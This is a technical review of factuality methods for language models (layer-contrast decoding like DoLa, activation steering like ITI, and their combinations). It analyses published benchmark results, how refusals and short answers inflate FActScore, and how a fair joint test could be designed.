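FActScore checks biographies claim by claim and reports the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. This percentage can rise when the model writes less. Suppose a reply contains 30 claims and 18 are right, which gives a score of 60 percent. If the model leaves out its 15 riskiest claims, of which 5 are right, the score rises to 87 percent, but the reader gets 13 correct facts instead of 18. Declining to write about obscure people has a similar effect, because FActScore leaves out questions that the model does not answer.

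*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the score, the percentage of questions answered and the number of claims per reply. Multiplying the three gives the approximate number of supported claims per question asked. The induced-hallucination rows are for the method that subtracts the predictions of a copy of the model deliberately made to hallucinate.

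| Model and method | Questions answered | Claims per reply | Claims supported | Supported claims per question | Unsupported claims per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| with DoLa | 40.7% | 48.7 | 61.3% | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| with induced hallucinations | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| with ITI | 41.9% | 40.8 | 62.4% | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| with TruthX | 40.6% | 43.7 | 65.3% | 11.6 | 6.2 |
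| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 77.0% | 37.6 | 52.5% | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| with DoLa | 55.8% | 46.7 | 59.8% | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| with a 7B amateur | 74.2% | 39.8 | 53.5% | 15.8 | 13.7 |
| with induced hallucinations | 46.9% | 43.4 | 59.5% | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| with ITI | 78.9% | 34.5 | 55.3% | 15.1 | 12.2 |

The unmodified 7B model scores 11 points higher than the unmodified 13B model, although it answers only half as many questions and gives fewer correct facts overall. The 13B model's largest gains similarly result from answering fewer questions. DoLa and induced hallucinations each raised its supported share by about seven points but lowered the share of questions it answered by 21 and 30 percentage points, respectively.

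DoLa's gain on the 13B model still looks useful, since the model made as many correct claims per question as before and about a quarter fewer unsupported ones. When decoding was contrasted with induced hallucinations, the same model lost a fifth of its correct claims. On the 7B model, DoLa added both correct and unsupported claims and lowered the share that were supported. ITI shortened both models' answers but barely changed the number of correct claims. Neither contrastive decoding nor activation steering improved long answers consistently.

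LongFact's usual combined score guards against short replies. It uses the share of claims that are supported and a second number, the count of supported claims divided by a target K that the tester chooses, with a maximum of 1:

combined score = 2 × share × coverage / (share + coverage)

With K = 64, a reply with 60 supported claims out of 75 has a share of 0.80 and a coverage of 0.94, so it scores 0.86. A shorter reply with 36 out of 40 has a higher share, 0.90, but a coverage of 0.56, so it scores 0.69. This explains the four-point loss that Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported for DoLa on LongFact with Llama-3.1-8B. DoLa's replies were slightly more accurate but gave fewer correct facts.

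Length and refusals can distort scores on short answers too. When Sun compared only answers of similar length, the learned adapter's one-point lead over greedy decoding on 100 TruthfulQA questions shrank to half a point. When Sun left out refusals, the adapter fell 2.2 points behind.

### Weaker use of supplied text

Bi and colleagues also found that the same methods make a model less likely to use information in its prompt. They gave Llama-2 chat models altered facts, such as "The creator of WWE Velocity is Stan Lee", and then asked questions that required several steps of reasoning from those facts. Unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 68.5 percent of the questions in line with the altered facts. The figure fell to 52.3 percent with DoLa, 51.9 with ITI, 50.1 with induced hallucinations and 26.7 with TruthX. Bi and colleagues attribute the drop to the methods making the model overconfident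 in what it learned in training. General damage to reasoning may contribute, but the drops were mostly larger in a second set-up that split each question into single steps (from 54.5 percent to 31.5 with ITI, for example). The result matters because a model needs the same ability to use newer facts from a search engine.

### Intervening at only some words

If most of the damage happens at words that state no fact, a method could avoid intervening at those words. ActLCD uses a trained controller to do this for layer contrast. It gained 3.3 points on the LongFact prompts where DoLa lost four. Zhang, Chen and colleagues present the controller as a way to improve factuality over a whole answer instead of one word at a time.

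A decoder may not learn to be selective without labelled examples. Sun's adapter had a gate that could switch it off at words that needed no correction, but the gate stayed 99.7 percent open on average. The adapter changed 15.3 percent of the 2,946 word pieces that Sun examined, and 53 percent of the changes affected function words. ActLCD's controller, by contrast, was trained on labelled words.

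For steering, Herbster and colleagues used the activation itself to decide. They measured its position ρ along the honesty direction and trained a classifier to find the boundary m between honest and dishonest text. Both of their methods change a word's activation only if ρ is below m. The first moves it to a fixed target among the honest examples. The second, mirror steering, moves it across the boundary in proportion to how far it was on the wrong side:

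new ρ = ρ + 2α × (m − ρ)

With m = 2 and α = 1, an activation at 1.5 moves to 2.5, one at −1 moves to 5, and one at 3 does not change. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the honesty vector. Judges scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty and 94 for coherence.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at every word | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
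| Fixed target, only below the boundary | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror steering, only below the boundary | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

Mirror steering lowered the MMLU score by three points instead of 13 and caused the least repetition over many turns, but it also restored less honesty. A weaker fixed vector might have produced a similar trade-off. The fixed-target method did worse than the fixed vector on MMLU because ordinary exam text lay below the boundary in this model, so the method steered words that needed no correction. With the compassion vector, where the boundary separated the examples better, the fixed-target method lost only four points and mirror steering lost almost none.

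When only the reply was steered and not the question, the fixed vector raised honesty to only 38 instead of 75, while coherence improved by two points. The harmful instruction in this test was in the prompt, so steering the prompt may matter less for ordinary factual questions. Herbster and colleagues did not test long factual answers, where a boundary would have to separate true claims from false ones within a single reply.

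## Using layer contrast and activation steering together

Turning up either method eventually reduces fluency, so a developer who wants more truthful answers might run both at moderate strength. They can run together because ITI shifts the outputs of attention heads while the layers run, and DoLa adjusts the word scores after the last layer. Li and colleagues describe ITI as "orthogonal to the choice of the decoding algorithm", meaning that it works with any rule for picking the next word. But the two gains may not add up, because DoLa computes both of its predictions from activations that ITI may already have changed.

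### When subtraction cancels the shift

A true word's lead over a false word is its score minus the false word's score. Layer contrast subtracts the lead in the early readout from the lead in the final readout. If steering raises the final lead by *a* and the early lead by *b*, it therefore raises the lead after contrast by *a* − *b*.

Suppose that steering raises the final lead by 1.0. The early readout either comes before the steered layer, so that *b* is 0, or after it, with *b* at 0.7:

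| Steering | Early lead | Final lead | Ordinary choice | Lead after contrast | Choice after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.5 | false | −0.5 | false |
| After the early readout | −1.0 | −0.5 | false | +0.5 | true |
| Before the early readout | −0.3 | −0.5 | false | −0.2 | false |

Neither method alone corrects this error. Using both corrects it if the steered layer comes after the readout, because the contrast then keeps the whole shift, but only 0.3 of the shift survives if the steered layer comes before the readout. The combination can also do worse than DoLa alone. If later layers weakened the shift, so that steering raised the early lead by 1.4 and the final lead by only 1.0, the lead after contrast would fall from −0.5 to −0.9.

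LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA probably resembles the last row. ITI mostly shifts heads in the early and middle layers, and DoLa usually picked layer 16 on this benchmark, so most of ITI's shift would enter before DoLa's readout at that layer. On GSM8K and FACTOR, DoLa works best with layers 0 to 15, so more of the shift would enter after the readout.

How much of the steering cancels also depends on whether the shift changes the early readout. If the steering direction has no effect on the output step at layer 16, the early lead stays the same and nothing cancels, even if steering was applied at an earlier layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early readouts are almost uniform, so a shift would barely change them. Contrast also does almost nothing on that model, so combining the two methods should work much like steering alone.

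A developer could avoid the cancellation by taking the early readout from an unsteered run. With a readout at layer 16 of 32, this means running the first half of the layers twice. PruneCD could avoid it with less computation because its amateur skips several layers. A shift added inside a skipped layer reaches only the expert, so the subtraction removes none of it.

### Steering can change which layer DoLa picks

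DoLa chooses the early layer whose prediction lies furthest from the final one, and steering moves these predictions by different amounts. In this invented example, "Olympia" and "Seattle" are the only two candidates, and steering happens before layer 16. The first three columns of figures give the probability of "Olympia":

| | Layer 16 | Layer 28 | Final layer | Divergence of layer 16 | Divergence of layer 28 | "Olympia" after contrast |
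|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10% | 30% | 45% | 0.082 | 0.012 | 88% |
| Steering | 55% | 80% | 60% | 0.001 | 0.024 | 27% |

Steering alone gives "Olympia" 60 percent, and DoLa alone gives it 88 percent, so each method gets the answer right on its own. With both, DoLa switches to layer 28, where "Olympia" is more probable than it is in the final layer, and the subtraction makes "Seattle" the most probable answer. If DoLa had stayed with layer 16, "Olympia" would have remained the most probable answer, with 55 percent.

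The example assumes that the last layers undo part of the shift, which may be rare in practice. Fixing the layer in advance, or choosing it from an unsteered run, would remove the risk.

### DoLa combined with another score adjustment

There appears to be no published test of ITI and DoLa running together. Sun tested each separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Chen and colleagues did the same on three Llama-2 chat models. The closest experiments pair DoLa with something other than a steering vector.

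Chen and colleagues added DoLa to Activation Decoding, which favours words that a few positions in the prompt predict strongly. Both methods adjust the scores, so this pairing avoids the cancellation described above. It does test whether two internal signals correct different errors. The table gives joint scores on TruthfulQA:

| Llama-2 chat model | Greedy decoding | DoLa | Activation Decoding | Both | Sum of the separate gains | Gain together |
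|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.8 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 13B | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 70B | 47.1 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 | 15.8 | 8.1 |

Combining the two methods produced about half to two thirds of the sum of their separate gains, and it beat the better single method only on the 7B model, by 0.6 points. Overlap explains some of the shortfall, since both methods gain partly by reducing refusals and can't remove the same refusal twice. But on the 70B model the combination refused 20.9 percent of questions, more than Activation Decoding alone (15.7 percent) and close to DoLa alone (23.0 percent). On the 13B model, its truthful and informative rates were within a point of DoLa's. DoLa's ratios probably vary more between candidate words than Activation Decoding's penalties do, in which case DoLa determines most word choices.

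The results on factual recall are no better. Across the three models and three recall tests, the pair had a higher share of exact matches than the better single method in two of nine comparisons, by 0.1 and 0.2 points, the same share in two, and a lower share in five, by up to 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the pair matches or beats the better method and that the two signals are partly complementary. Their conclusion fits the 7B model, but with the 13B model the pair did worse than Activation Decoding alone on all three tests.

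### DoLa on models trained to be factual

A second experiment fine-tunes the model before applying DoLa. In the preprint *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write several answers to each prompt. They used FActScore to count the supported claims in each answer, then trained the models to prefer the more accurate answer of each pair. The test prompts asked for biographies of 59 people and answers to six questions about each of 50 medical conditions.

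The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct. The comparison model received ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks.

| Model and test | Ordinary tuning | Ordinary tuning with DoLa | Factuality tuning | Factuality tuning with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, biographies | 56.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, medical | 63.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 70.1 | 69.6 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
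| Llama-2-7B, medical | 63.5 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 79.4 |

DoLa raised the accuracy of the factuality-tuned models in three of four cases. Its effect on the ordinary models did not reliably predict its effect on the tuned ones. For LLaMA-7B, DoLa lowered accuracy on medical questions by 5.4 points before factuality tuning and raised it by 6.0 points afterward, while its gain on biographies shrank from 18.6 points to 5.2.

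The claim counts make the result look weaker. On LLaMA-7B's biographies, DoLa cut the wrong claims per answer from 3.75 to 2.00, but it also cut the correct ones from 14.81 to 12.44. Only the same model's medical answers clearly improved, with 0.59 more correct claims and 0.75 fewer wrong ones. On Llama-2's medical answers, both counts changed by only 0.03.

ITI, using directions derived from claims that FActScore had marked right or wrong, was more accurate than DoLa in three of the four comparisons on the ordinary models. The preprint combines only DoLa with the factuality-tuned models, and calls this "not a comprehensive evaluation". Its figures may also be out of date. They imply that factuality tuning cut Llama-2-Chat's error rate by 58 percent on biographies and 40 percent on medical questions, but the published version (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) gives 53 and 50 percent.

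On a conference poster, Chuang and colleagues cite this paper and the Activation Decoding paper as evidence that DoLa is useful with fine-tuned models and alongside other decoding methods. The evidence supports the weaker claim that DoLa usually doesn't do much harm when added to another method and sometimes adds a few points.

### Combinations built into one method

Some methods for models that process images are designed to combine steering and contrast. *ASCD* (2025), short for Attention-Steerable Contrastive Decoding, steers the model's attention in two opposite directions and contrasts the two resulting predictions. Negative steering produces the amateur prediction by making the model rely less on the image and more on what usually follows in text. The positively steered prediction replaces the ordinary one as the expert.

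In this design, the two steering effects add up instead of cancelling. If positive steering raises the true word's lead by 1.0 and negative steering lowers it by 0.7, subtracting the second result from the first raises the lead by 1.7. A similar design for text would run a model twice, once with ITI's vector added and once with it subtracted. This would also double any unwanted effect of the vector, such as a preference for refusals.

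*The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) combines visual steering with an adjustment opposite to DoLa's. It averages the scores read out from several layers just before the last and mixes them into the final scores. The paper's reason is that meaningful words are often more active in the second-to-last layer than in the last. This resembles the errors Ranade described, where a right answer leads and then loses. Mixing keeps most of a shift that appears in both readouts. With 30 percent weight on the earlier layers, the shifts of 1.0 and 0.7 from the first example would raise the lead by 0.91, compared with 0.3 under subtraction.

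### DoLa as a diagnostic for steering

Early readouts can also be used to study a model before steering it. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* with FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google. The encoder in these models reads the whole input, and the decoder writes the answer, using the encoder's output at every layer. The study is about following instructions, not factual accuracy.

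They first ran DoLa on IFEval, which tests models on instructions that a program can verify, such as ending with a given phrase. DoLa raised the smallest model's score from 20.4 to 22.9 percent but lowered the largest model's from 28.8 to 25.3 percent, and the layer readouts suggested why. In one case where DoLa helped, the required word "lacking" ranked 3,992nd at layer 12 of 24, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the end, and contrast lifted it to first. In a case where DoLa failed, the required ending was already present in the intermediate layer, so contrast favoured the ordinary prose that the last layers had added.

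Because the readouts were unstable, the researchers turned to steering. They tested it on MemoTrap, whose prompts ask a model to end a familiar proverb with an unexpected word. From 100 examples, they computed the direction at one decoder layer that most raises the probability of the requested word relative to the familiar one, then added it to the activations at that layer. On 300 other examples, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 92.3 percent for the small model, from 65.7 to 98.7 percent for the base model and from 52.0 to 99.7 percent for the large model.

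The researchers chose the steering layer by trying every decoder layer on the test examples and reporting the best, not by using DoLa. This inflates the scores a little but can't explain gains of 32 to 48 points. The best layer in the large model was layer 10. In the "lacking" example, the readout that diverged most from the final prediction was at layer 22, and steering that late in the network did little. DoLa's rule would therefore have been a bad guide to where to steer. The researchers think this is because the late layers still change the word rankings after the answer is fixed in the underlying activations.

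The main results also don't compare the two methods directly, since DoLa ran on IFEval and steering on MemoTrap.

### What a direct test would measure

A proper test would run a recent instruction-tuned model in four versions on the same questions: unmodified, with steering, with layer contrast, and with both. The interaction between the methods is then:

interaction = score with both − score with steering − score with contrast + unmodified score

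If the scores were 65, 64, 63 and 60 in that order, the interaction would be −2. The pair would score highest, but its gain would be two points less than the sum of the separate gains. Interactions are harder to measure than gains because an interaction combines two gaps between methods. Chance can shift each gap by about three points on the full TruthfulQA, so it could produce an interaction of more than four points.

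Researchers would also have to tune the two methods together, because the best steering strength may change once contrast keeps, cancels or amplifies the shift from steering. Two further versions would test the mechanism, one with an unsteered early readout and one with the contrast layer fixed in advance. If the plain combination does worse than the version with the unsteered readout, cancellation is the likely cause.

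Joint scores alone could be misleading. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that ITI raised refusals from 12.7 to 21.6 percent, while DoLa lowered them to 7.2 percent. Combining the methods could improve the score simply because DoLa removes refusals that ITI added, so the test should report results on answered questions separately, as Sun recommends.

The combined loss of fluency matters as much as the gain in factuality. Both methods can make long answers repetitive, and together they could cause more repetition than either alone. The test should therefore include answers of several hundred words, count repeated phrases and supported claims, and score coherence and general ability. All four versions would need the same repetition penalty, since Chuang and colleagues found that it helps DoLa and hurts ordinary decoding.

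The fairest comparison would use Raj's limit on lost capability and run each version at its most truthful setting within that limit. If the two methods together at half strength are more truthful than either alone at full strength within that limit, there is a practical reason to combine them. Sun also suggests combining changes to word scores with a reasoning step. Running all four versions with and without that step would show whether steering and contrast correct any errors that remain after reasoning.
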